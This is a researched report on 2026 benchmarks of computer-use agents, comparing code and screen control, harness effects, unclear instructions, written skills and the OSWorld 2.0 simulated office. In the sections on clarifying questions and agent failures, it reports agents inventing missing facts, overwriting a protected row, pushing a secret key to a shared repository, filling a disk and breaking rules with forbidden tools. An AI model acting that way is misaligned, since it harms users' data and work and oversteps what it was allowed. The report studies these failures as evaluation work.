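Removing screen control made no measurable difference to the score. The averages with and without it differed by half a point, far less than the 3.2-point spread among the three runs without it. But the agent needed about 12% more steps without screen control. Removing the accessibility tree lowered the score by 2.8 points, and the score fell in every run.

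The version "without screen control" could still press buttons and fill in fields through the accessibility tree, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without an application's windows. The benchmark also matters, because if scripts can do much of the work in nearly half the tasks, the mouse is needed less. Every version kept its access to code, so the experiment doesn't show how much code contributed. An agent with a shell can in principle also script a screenshot or a click, although the researchers had removed the direct tools for doing so.

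The skill, a set of written instructions for using the channels, mainly prevented malformed requests. The system rejected 17.4% of the agent's accessibility and screen requests as malformed without the skill, and 1.4% with it.

Wang and colleagues compared the complete system with CUA Driver on three more models. All three scored higher with the complete system, by 2.9 to 12.9 points. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest gain, which came mostly from tasks where it had reached the 100-step limit with CUA Driver.

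The models used the same channels differently. GPT-5.4 sent 80% of its requests to the two desktop channels through the accessibility tree, Grok 4.7 sent 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only 6% that way and did nearly everything else with screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Claude also switched channels after only one of 55 errors, while GPT-5.4 switched after 37% of its errors. Claude still outscored GPT-5.4, 71.6% to 65.6%, so a strong model can do well while mostly ignoring the channel that helped another model most.

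The other three models often looked through one channel and acted through another. In about 30% of the tasks where they used the screen channel, they used it only for screenshots and clicked and typed through the accessibility tree. In one task, GPT-5.4 typed a value into a field in the image editor GIMP. The tree didn't show the new value, so the agent took a screenshot to confirm it, then pressed "OK" through the tree.

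Results from a later version of the system complicate the case for putting code first. The researchers instructed the agent to send all desktop input through the desktop tools and not to script it from the shell. GPT-5.4 then issued 44% fewer shell commands and a third more desktop requests, and its score rose by 4.4 points to 70.1%. But the researchers also changed several other things and report only one run of the new version, so the shift away from the shell may not have caused the increase.

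On a Mac benchmark, agents could do many of the tasks with AppleScript or command-line utilities alone, so the comparison of the two desktop interfaces used 28 tasks selected because they needed the graphical interface. Even on these, GPT-5.4 made 29% of its requests through the shell and only 22% through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It completed 25 tasks with the new system and 24 with CUA Driver, though at about half the cost.

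### Dividing the work between agents

A designer can also assign code and screen control to separate agents. In CoAct-1 (2025), one agent plans the job and hands each part to either a "Programmer", which writes code, or a "GUI Operator", which uses the screen.

CoAct-1 is one of the few combined systems that ordinary users have scored. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people write their own tasks, watch two unnamed agents attempt them side by side and vote for the better one. After 2,201 votes, CoAct-1 ranked fifth of twelve agents, and users judged 41.8% of its attempts correct. Claude Sonnet 4, working from the screen, ranked first, with 52.0% judged correct. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often did well on scripted benchmarks but chose the wrong tool, or misused the right one, on users' tasks.

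That finding is a useful warning about adding more channels, but the ranking is poor evidence against code. CoAct-1 appeared in only 110 votes, so its 41.8% has a margin of error of about nine points. The agents also ran on different models. The researchers removed tasks that were incompatible with a graphical interface, which excluded some of the work where code has the greatest advantage. All twelve agents date from 2025 or earlier.

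StateAct, from July 2026, relies more on code. It tries to read and change a program's state directly, and calls on a separate screen agent only for visual work. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft list its results on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld 1.0 with 108 much longer tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, it fully completed 26.9% of tasks at a cost of about $7.80 per task. In the benchmark's own screenshot-based harness, the same model completed 20.6% at $72.40 per task, according to figures that Agashe and colleagues reproduce. The costs come from different teams that may have calculated them differently, but this alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

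### How much of Agent S4's gain came from code

The largest gain reported for a single model in this group comes from Agent S4, the system in which one agent writes interfaces for another. In tests by Agashe and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model from Alibaba, completed 5.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks with a fixed set of mouse, keyboard and screenshot actions. With the interfaces Agent S4 developed, it completed 25.9%, or 4.7 times as many, at slightly lower cost.

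The new interfaces weren't the only change. In the first set-up, the harness translated the model's requests into mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, it let the model run Python and shell commands directly. Agashe and colleagues also ran the second harness without any added interfaces, and this shows how the gain divides. On the 92 tasks that they hadn't used to select the interfaces, the results were:

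- 15 tasks completed with the code-running harness alone;
- 17 with a small starter set of interfaces that people had written;
- 22 with the interfaces that Agent S4 had developed.

The harness alone completed 16.3% of these tasks, and the evolved interfaces raised that to 23.9%. More than half of the overall gain in completion rate seems to have come with the code-running harness. The harness seems to account for even more of the gain in partial score, the average share of points earned per task, which was 20.7% with the fixed interface, 45.7% with the harness alone and 47.0% with the evolved interfaces. The fixed-interface figure covers all 108 tasks and the other two cover 92, so the split is approximate. Agent S4's interfaces seem to have helped mainly by letting the agent finish tasks that were nearly complete.

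In one example, the agent had to crop a watermark out of a promotional video and export a file smaller than one mebibyte. With the starter set, it worked in the window of Shotcut, a video editor. It typed the crop values again and again and ran out of steps after 87 minutes. With an evolved interface, it wrote the edit as a Shotcut project file and had Shotcut's engine render it without opening the window, which took less than half as many steps. This was one of the 16 tasks that the researchers used to choose between interfaces, so it isn't an independent test of the method.

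The evolved interfaces also worked with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which completed 18 of the 92 tasks with them and 16 with the starter set, a difference that could easily be luck. When the researchers evaluated a single set of interfaces six times on the 16 selection tasks, the agent completed between two and four of them each time.

The comparison between the two harnesses is still the closest these studies come to testing free code against screen control with one model, but it isn't a clean test because the code-running harness has other features that could affect the results. It summarises old material when the context fills up. If the model stops without requesting an action, the harness also prompts it up to three times to continue or confirm that it has finished, which could rescue some tasks it would otherwise abandon.

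### Harness effects as large as the choice of channel

Details unrelated to code can change scores even more. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 OSWorld 1.0 tasks with 126 versions of the harness. All versions acted through the screen, but they differed, for example, in how the model had to write its actions and how many past screenshots it received.

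One comparison changed only the set of actions. In one version, the model called a single tool and gave positions on a scale from 0 to 999. In the other, it called separate functions for clicking, dragging and typing, and gave positions in pixels. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 81.6% with the first version and 28.9% with the second, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.7% and 87.7%. Testing the two models with only one version could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better at using a computer.

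Many of the failures were trivial. On a task about adding music to a presentation, Qwen3.8 Flash Next wrote a coordinate as a list containing 780 instead of the plain number the harness required. The harness rejected the request three times without explanation and ended the task before the agent had done anything. With the other set of actions, the same model completed the task. When Zhao and colleagues added error messages, the model corrected 98.7% of its invalid requests within three attempts.

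The strongest model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, was much steadier, scoring between 84% and 94% in the middle 80% of harness versions. Harness effects may therefore matter less as models improve, but most comparisons of code and screen used weaker models. The Microsoft group saw a milder form of the same effect when they swapped their system's mouse and keyboard commands for Claude-style ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.8 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 2.0, almost as much as it lost without the accessibility tree. Giving two models identical tools can still favour the one trained with similar tools.

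The same difficulty affects web tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks across 20 websites modelled on services such as Slack and Notion. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% in the coding agent OpenCode, but 30.3% in a general-purpose browser agent.

Kerboua and colleagues' scores don't show how much of the coding agents' advantage in web work came from their ability to code. The agents also had a connector for reading pages and operating the browser, and tools for transcribing audio and extracting frames from video. Without the audio and video tools, Claude Code's success rate on the 79 tasks involving such media fell from 57.0% to 26.6%.

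The two Gemini set-ups also handled audio and video differently, but this can't explain the whole gap, because OpenCode led by 47.5% to 26.2% on tasks with only text and images. Kerboua and colleagues caution against crediting either the model or the harness alone. They add that a shared limit of 50 steps doesn't give agents equal resources, because some use more text or different tools within a step.

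### Confounds that remain

None of these experiments tests one model on the same tasks with free code alone, screen control alone, and both. Wu and colleagues tested free code but had no screen agent to compare it with, Zhou and colleagues compared screen control with restricted commands, and the Microsoft group included code in every version. Someone could run the missing experiment with existing software. It would need several models, because they use code and screen control so differently, and each model would need a form of both that suits it.

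"Screen control alone" would also need a strict definition. Agashe and colleagues point out that agents in OSWorld 2.0's screenshot-based harness spend 24.7% of their actions on terminal commands, typing them into a window and reading the output from screenshots. Comparing such an agent with a coding agent partly compares an awkward way of running code with a convenient one, so it probably understates the difference between clicking and programming.

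The results also depend on the software. Most of the applications are free Linux programs, and many save files in formats that scripts can edit directly. The version of an application can matter too. Wu and colleagues gave an agent the same tasks in four releases of QGIS, a mapping program, and had it work through code. The agent's success rate rose from 41% in the oldest release to 69% in the newest, which had clearer descriptions and more ready-made operations.

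Desktop benchmarks of this kind mostly contain tasks whose results a program can check, and a program can often do those tasks too. Tasks that people judge by reading or looking, such as making a clear slide, are harder to include, but they are also the ones where an agent that can see the page is most likely to have an advantage.

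## Plain language as a way to instruct an agent

Someone who wanted a list of lapsed customers from a spreadsheet used to need to know how to build one with filters or a lookup formula. Some argue that with an agent, the user only has to describe the result: "List everyone who ordered last year but not this year." Plain language thus seems to close what Donald Norman in 1986 called the "gulf of execution", the problem of turning a goal into operations. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' control over decisions, describes a less complete change, in which much of the difficulty now lies in guessing how the model will interpret the words.

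### Dijkstra's objection

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected the idea in a short essay, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD667, 1979), decades before anyone could try it on this scale. He accepted that people dislike the exactness that programming demands, but he thought it protected them. Formal notation has a few simple rules, and a computer can reject text that breaks them. Programming languages had gradually improved until many careless mistakes produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. Ordinary language lacks this protection, and Dijkstra wrote that its naturalness comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

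A formula with a missing bracket stops with an error, but the instruction "remove the duplicate customers" runs without an error even if it is unclear whether two people called J. Smith at different addresses count as duplicates. Dijkstra doubted that giving the machine more of the work would leave the person with less to do. People and machines have to communicate across any interface, and a new one can add work for both.

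The usual reply is that Dijkstra had in mind a machine that follows instructions literally, while an agent can open the customer list, see that the two J. Smiths have different phone numbers, and ask the user about them. Dijkstra also expected natural-language programming to fail, and people now use it every day. But the reply holds only if agents notice such gaps in their instructions and ask about them. Having the agent write code doesn't help much, because the model decides what "duplicate" means before it writes any.

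### Aligning a text box

One OSWorld 1.0 task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this is clear enough. "Align" could mean shifting the text inside the box or moving the box across the slide. One reviewer thought it more naturally meant the text, and the other found it ambiguous. On two of the slides, several boxes also form a single group, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group. One reviewer now considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed that it meant only the text in the top box, which is what the benchmark's makers intended.

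These readings combine into at least four different presentations. All of them would look finished, and none would produce an error message.

The reviewers noticed that those more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction hopelessly unclear. One of them recalled a manager in an early job who gave vague formatting instructions and was upset when the slides didn't match what he had in mind. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the benchmark's tasks, because students completed the other 72%. The true share could be higher, since some students may have guessed right.

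Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much unclear wording lowers agents' success rates. They had a language model rewrite the OSWorld 1.0 instructions to state what each checker looks for, without giving away the steps. For example, one task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table of citation figures, and the new version specified which figures to copy from his profile. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Kimi K2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%.

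The models were no better at using the software than before. GPT-5 also completed 57.6% of the tasks in all three attempts, up from 45.4%, so some of its apparent unreliability probably came from interpreting the instructions differently each time. Some of the added details, such as exact file names, may matter more to a checker than to a person.

### What instructions leave out

An instruction can fall short in several ways, and the remedy depends on the problem. Three examples in this table come from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help. The example of a professional standard is invented.

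| Problem | Example | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Count the "quick" pit stops in a racing database, with no time limit given | The user, or sometimes a file |
| Ambiguous wording | List the countries in the Middle East | The user |
| Unstated professional standard | Prepare a table for the auditors, who expect negative figures in parentheses | A style guide, earlier work or an experienced colleague |
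| Conflicting instructions | Report on schools in northern California, with southern ones named | Someone with the authority to choose |

People can easily leave professional standards out of an instruction because they take them for granted. Conflicting instructions are a different problem because more context may not resolve them. If the travel policy caps hotels at $200 and a manager asks for one at $260, an agent can find both instructions and still not know which to follow.

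Most experiments create gaps by deleting parts of a complete instruction. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, instead studied what people leave out of real requests. They collected two weeks of requests that three junior researchers made to a research agent. In 176 cases, the junior researchers added information to their request after seeing an answer. Limits such as a time period or place were missing from 45% of the original requests, the precise technical term from 37%, and preferences about the answer from 33%.

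Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the edited questions to three research agents. The reports met the original requirements less well, especially when limits or technical terms were missing. But for the two agents whose citations they could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. Checking a report's references would therefore do little to reveal that it had answered a different question.

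### Whether agents ask

The research agents usually answered as if nothing were missing. When they did notice a gap, they tended to state an assumption and carry on.

Agents that can operate apps often fail at tasks because they don't get the information they need from the user. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps, such as shopping and email. In each task the agent had to ask for a missing detail, report that the request was impossible, seek approval, or do some combination of these. A language model played the user and answered only questions about what the agent needed to know. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had all the answers in advance, 41.8% when it had to ask for them, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer.

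The agents that Chen and colleagues tested asked all the necessary questions in the tasks they completed. In the tasks they failed, they asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were about something else. Sometimes an agent recognised that a fact was missing and invented it.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the details an agent can work out from those it has to ask for. Agents received a simulated iPhone and a log of 3,051 past activities by its fictional owner. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant, but only the owner knows the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of the 130 tasks. On average, a task had 0.89 details that only the owner could supply, and the seven agents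 asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task. None obtained more than 44% of those details.

In one case, the owner asked for a round trip without giving dates, and the agent left the dates that the app had filled in. Where they could, the researchers chose correct answers that differed from such defaults, so guessing probably does more harm in these tasks than in ordinary life. Agents asked more than twice as often when the owner's usual choice was unavailable, so they seem to respond more readily to an obstacle on the screen than to a gap in the request.

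Agents sometimes guess correctly, which makes the problem harder to see in test scores. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested whether browser agents could select the right item after an ambiguous request. Four models produced 78 successful runs, all of which were examined, and three of the models accounted for 64 of them. In 55 of those 64, the request still fitted at least two items when the agent made its choice, and only three of the choices followed an answer from the user. Agents also guess instead of asking in the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

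An agent that asks more questions doesn't always do better. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks in a simulated company and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked about eight times as many questions as Gemini 3 Pro. Asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 6.5 percentage points and Gemini's by 4.8, a difference of only one or two tasks. A common fault was packing several questions into one.

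How available the agent thinks the user is can also affect its work. In a separate set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when it was told the user was waiting to help, and its partial score rose by 25.6 points. When it was told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. So a person who tells an agent not to bother them may get worse work.

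These simulated users all answer immediately and know what they want. Real users may be in a meeting or may not have decided, so the experiments probably overstate how much clarifying questions help. However, developers can train agents to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to judge when a question is worthwhile. It asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, which included complete instructions as well as vague ones.

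### Examples and plans

An example can settle many choices at once. Last month's report, for instance, shows the column order, the rounding and the tone, including details nobody would think to list. It doesn't show which of these choices were deliberate. If the report left out the Leeds office because it was closed that month, the agent may leave it out again.

The activity log in Ning and colleagues' experiment works like a large collection of examples, and it both helped and hurt. Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the inferable details right with the 50 most relevant entries, compared with 35% without any. The rest of the log didn't improve this result. With the full log, the model asked about only 21% of the details that only the owner knew, instead of 34%. Agents also did worse when the owner's habits had recently changed or the new request departed from them.

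A plan lets the user see how the agent has interpreted the instruction before it starts work. For the slides, the agent might write, "I will right-align the text in the top box and leave the boxes where they are." The user may never have thought about the difference between aligning the text and moving the boxes, but can now say which is right. This benefit is separate from using plan review to stop unsafe actions.

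The person has to be able to correct the agent's plan before the work starts. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents often stated their assumptions and continued without waiting for a reply. In three of four comparisons, their reports lost more quality than those of agents that noticed nothing unclear in the request. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because the agents may have done so mainly when the request was especially unclear.

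Ning and colleagues tested having the agent look for gaps and ask about them before execution. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and it obtained 85.0% of the details that only the owner knew, up from 25.7%. It also asked far more often, and more than half of its requests were unnecessary.

Some gaps in an instruction don't show up until the agent starts work. Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps in each of 150 database questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. It noticed conflicting instructions more easily, since both statements were often in the text. A plan based on the instruction alone will miss some gaps, so an agent that has shown the user its plan may still need to stop later and ask. With access to the database, Claude answered only 39.3% of the questions correctly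 within three attempts, compared with 90.7% when it had the missing information from the start.

### Written skills

A skill stores the precise details of an instruction so that nobody has to repeat them. For example, a firm could write in a skill that "revenue" excludes tax and that two totals must match before the monthly report goes out. A user could then just ask the agent to "prepare the March report". This kind of skill defines what counts as correct work, whereas the skill in Hybrid Computer Use mainly prevented malformed requests.

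The most detailed test is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 87 tasks in eight fields. Contributors supplied skills for each kind of task, drawn from public collections or their own experience, but were not allowed to include the answers. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The task instructions didn't mention the skills, so the agents had to find them. A program checked the results.

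With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 14 office tasks it rose from 40.5% to 53.0%, and on the nine finance tasks from 19.1% to 33.3%. Natural science gained most, from 42.0% to 70.8%, perhaps because models know less about its specialised procedures. Short skills worked better than exhaustive ones. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so a firm would probably see a smaller average gain from adding skills to its ordinary work.

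Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting, and all three did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some used up effort on writing them, and some followed wrong advice that was stated confidently. The supplied skills thus seem to help by adding knowledge that the model lacks and can't gain by writing a procedure down.

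The agent must also be able to follow the procedure. The weakest model in SkillsBench gained only 4.1 points from skills. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which checks the steps as well as the result in 842 test environments, likewise found that skills mainly helped the strongest models. Weaker agents often skipped required steps in order to produce the final document.

### What the person still has to know

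Plain language removes much of the need to know menus, formulas and commands, but the person still has to know what the work is for and what the agent must not do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information matters by removing the goal, the context or the rules from the instructions for 48 mostly technical tasks, such as transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. The table shows averages for 20 combinations of model and harness.

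| Missing from the instruction | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the rules, agents finished just as much work but broke a rule in 95% of runs. These figures don't show how often this would happen in an office, because agents can't be expected to follow rules they haven't been given, and the researchers had put forbidden tools within reach. But leaving out a rule is dangerous because the finished result can still look fine, whereas the user will notice a missing goal because it usually prevents the agent from finishing.

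Answering agents' questions doesn't make up for missing rules either. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents asked would have raised the success rate by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when the rules were missing. They advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

The person also has to judge the result. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry failed tasks up to five times. GPT-5 reached 64.5% when told only that it had failed, and 73.0% when a simulated user explained what was wrong. The simulated user had information from the checker, but a real user has to find the fault. Anyone can see that the wrong text box has moved, even without knowing where the alignment menu is, but seeing that a medical report covers the wrong group of patients takes knowledge of the subject.

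## Tests of office work in simulated workplaces

Judging an agent's work in a real office takes someone who knows what the result should have been. Researchers can avoid this by simulating the office. They copy its software, fill it with invented or adapted records, and decide in advance what those records should look like when a task is done. They can then give the same task to any number of agents and have a program check each result.

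### How researchers build a workplace

The most detailed example is *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes 108 tasks that use ordinary desktop applications and 31 websites on the researchers' own servers. MailHub imitates Gmail, TeamChat imitates Slack, and ExpenseFlow imitates Oracle's expense system. Live websites would be unsuitable because they change their layout, block automated visitors and keep a history that the researchers can't reset. The researchers renamed the copies partly so that an agent that closed a tab wouldn't end up on the real Gmail.

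Before each task, a program loads the starting records, such as the emails in the inbox and the payments in the bank account. Names, dates and amounts match across the sites, so an agent can trace a payment from a receipt to a bank statement. When the agent stops, the checker reads the sites' records and any files the agent uploaded.

In ten of the tasks, new information such as an email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. In six, information is missing or inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from the facts supplied for that task.

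Tasks have an average of 27.25 checks each. Most checks are programs that look for something definite, such as an amount in a form. Others are yes-or-no questions that a language model answers, such as whether an email suits its purpose. These questions account for 11.53% of the total score. In a trial on 20 tasks, the model agreed with human graders on 98.5% of the questions.

Good checks are hard to write. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the checker checks only the stops along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. An overly strict checker can reject a correct answer over a harmless difference in format. To catch both faults, two people worked through each task and several agents attempted it before it was added to the task set.

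The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in OSWorld 1.0. These times are rough because they come from two annotators who each chose a range such as "2–5 hours". More than 40% of the tasks come from outside office work, in research, education and creative production, and some involve editing video or rebuilding a machine part from a drawing.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

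One task is to claim back the cost of a trip. The user has attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent must follow the reimbursement guideline, fill in the expense report, attach the evidence and submit the claim. The guideline is already open in a word processor, and the email, bank and expense sites are open in the browser. Yuan and colleagues describe one agent's attempt:

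1. The agent read the guideline, which gives an account code for each kind of expense and rules for attachments.
2. It looked for receipts in the inbox. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the room, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The figure the agent needed was the total, $2,353.99.
3. At step 139 it opened an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
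4. At step 249 it filtered the bank account for travel payments, to check two flights and two stays against the receipts.
5. It wrote a Python script that assembled three documents from screenshots of the evidence.
6. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

The task also includes an email that arrives partway through and changes the claim, and an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

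The attempt scored 0.76 out of 1. The agent had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Someone who saw only the confirmation page, with its report number, would have thought the job was done, but a finance department would probably have sent the claim back. The full-completion measure gives no partial credit, so it counts the attempt as a failure.

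### Full completion since June 2026

OSWorld 2.0 has new releases from time to time, which correct its tasks, websites and checkers. Yuan and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one release. In their experiments, which used the release of 24 June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. Most later results use the release of 8 August. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research report that Claude Opus 5 completed 38 of the 108 tasks (35.19%) in the August release using Hybrid Computer Use, their interface that combines code, the accessibility tree and the screen.

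Other sources give higher figures. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, publishes the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Steel.dev compiles scores from many sources and notes the conditions behind each score.

| Agent | Release | Full completion | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, standard screen harness | 24 June | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
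| Claude Opus 4.8 with StateAct | 24 June | 26.9% | 61.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, standard screen harness | 8 August | 31.4% | 68.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's harness | 8 August | 32.0% | 66.9% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use | 8 August | 32.4% | 72.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 with Hybrid Computer Use | 8 August | 35.2% | 72.1% | Wang and colleagues |
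| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 August, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5, top leaderboard entry | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |

The last two rows need caution. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for its test of Claude Fable 5.1, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. The software company Vellum says the model scored zero wherever its safeguards stopped it from working, which probably lowered its overall score.

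Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with scores of 44.33% and 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108. If each comes from a single run, some tasks must be missing, and 44.33% would fit 43 tasks out of 97. The two rows may also come from different releases. The best result with a known release and unmodified tasks is therefore about 35%, although current agents may well do better.

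Some of the rise since June comes from better harnesses. On the June release, StateAct raised Claude Opus 4.8's result by about six points. On the August release, Hybrid Computer Use raised Claude Opus 5's result by about four points, or roughly four tasks. Better models probably explain much of the rest, but corrections to the tasks may also have helped. Yuan and colleagues had the June runs of four models labelled, and 31% to 43% of each model's runs showed signs of a mismatch between what the agent did and what the test recorded. In one visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 handled the problem correctly but lost its remaining points because of a fault in the checker.

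OpenAI's own partial score for GPT-6 Astra is 72.6%, almost the same as the one in the table, but it covers only the tasks that work offline.

The agents can be slow. With Hybrid Computer Use, Claude Opus 5 averaged 114 minutes and $22.67 per task, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 38 minutes and $10.03 but completed three fewer tasks.

### Why partial scores run so far ahead

A partial score of 72% doesn't mean that an agent gets 72% of the way through every task. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that every task had 27 checks and the agent passed each with a probability of 0.72, independently of the others. The chance of passing them all would be

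0.72^27 ≈ 0.00014

or about one task in 7,000. Claude Opus 5 completed more than one in three, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. It got 38 tasks entirely right, and on the other 70 its partial score must have averaged about 57%. The same arithmetic gives about 43% for the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 left incomplete in June.

The two measures can also rank agents differently. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% to 48.9%, but completed fewer tasks, 13.0% to 18.2%. Similarly, Steel.dev lists Simular's agent Sai with a partial score of 73.0%, slightly above that of Claude Opus 5 with Hybrid Computer Use, but Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks.

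Epoch AI's chart of the results uses full completion. That is the better measure if nobody will check the work before it takes effect, because one wrong field can invalidate an expense claim. It is too strict if a person will review the work, since the remaining fault may take two minutes to fix. The partial score doesn't measure time saved either, because a reviewer who knows that a claim scored 0.76 still has to find the errors, and might have to go through every receipt to do so.

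Longer tasks are much harder for agents to finish. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% and GPT-5.5 completed 24%. None of the four models in this analysis completed any of the 17 tasks that take longer than about two and three-quarter hours. Moving page elements are another obstacle. In a hotel booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts across the page. People do this easily, but by the time an agent has studied its screenshot and clicked, the close button has often moved.

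### What agents get wrong

Yuan and colleagues found that agents in the June tests could generally click and write code well enough. Their failures more often came from losing track of the task.

In a purchase-order task, a manager posts budget rules and approved vendors in TeamChat. While the agent is filling in the order, a new message makes an exception for one item. A later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 worked mainly in the visible workbook and kept it intact, but its order was also wrong because it missed an approval that came in late.

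Depending on the model, 75% to 83% of runs ended with important work undone or the result insufficiently checked. GPT-5.5 labeled the runs, including its own, and people then verified the labels. Recovering from mistakes or repairing them made up less than 7% of the agents' activity.

Some agents did stop to ask. In the visa task, the certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the gap, asked the user for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence. In the tests of unclear instructions, agents also often carried on without information that only the user had.

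An agent can also do harm that its score may not show. One pushed a project containing a secret key to a shared code repository. Another detected that only 398 MB of disk space was left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and ended up filling the disk. The researchers report such side effects separately from the score.

All these observations concern models from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra complete more tasks, but their higher scores don't show which of these faults have become rarer.

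### A fictional company run by code alone

Agents make similar mistakes when they don't use the screen, so operating it can't explain every such failure. In April 2026 Ivanov and colleagues published an experiment in which a coding agent operated a fictional company's Odoo software, which keeps sales, stock, purchasing and staff records in one system. The agent had a command line, a database login and basic examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation, so it had to query the system to work out how it was organised.

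In a typical scenario, one customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent must divide the stock between them and have more chairs made as needed. It must also keep a gross margin of at least 25% and buy as cheaply as possible without raising the list price. A program then compares the database with the correct outcome to check whether the agent met the constraints, found the best solution, linked the records properly and followed the company's policies.

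In a first trial of ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order and choosing the cheapest vendor, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. This is a score on the checks, not the share of scenarios that the agent got entirely right. It is still impressive, because the agent had to discover the software's layout for itself.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. As the scenarios gained constraints, the agents first produced plans that worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, the plans no longer met the constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its API calls and scored lower overall.

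When the policy was to buy only from American vendors, the agent judged them by name, with a test that began like this:

`"American" in vendor.name or "Northern" in vendor.name`

A correct test, using the country code, would have been even shorter:

`vendor.country_code == "US"`

With the agent's version, a Canadian firm called Northern Office Supply would pass and an Ohio firm called Miller Furniture would fail.

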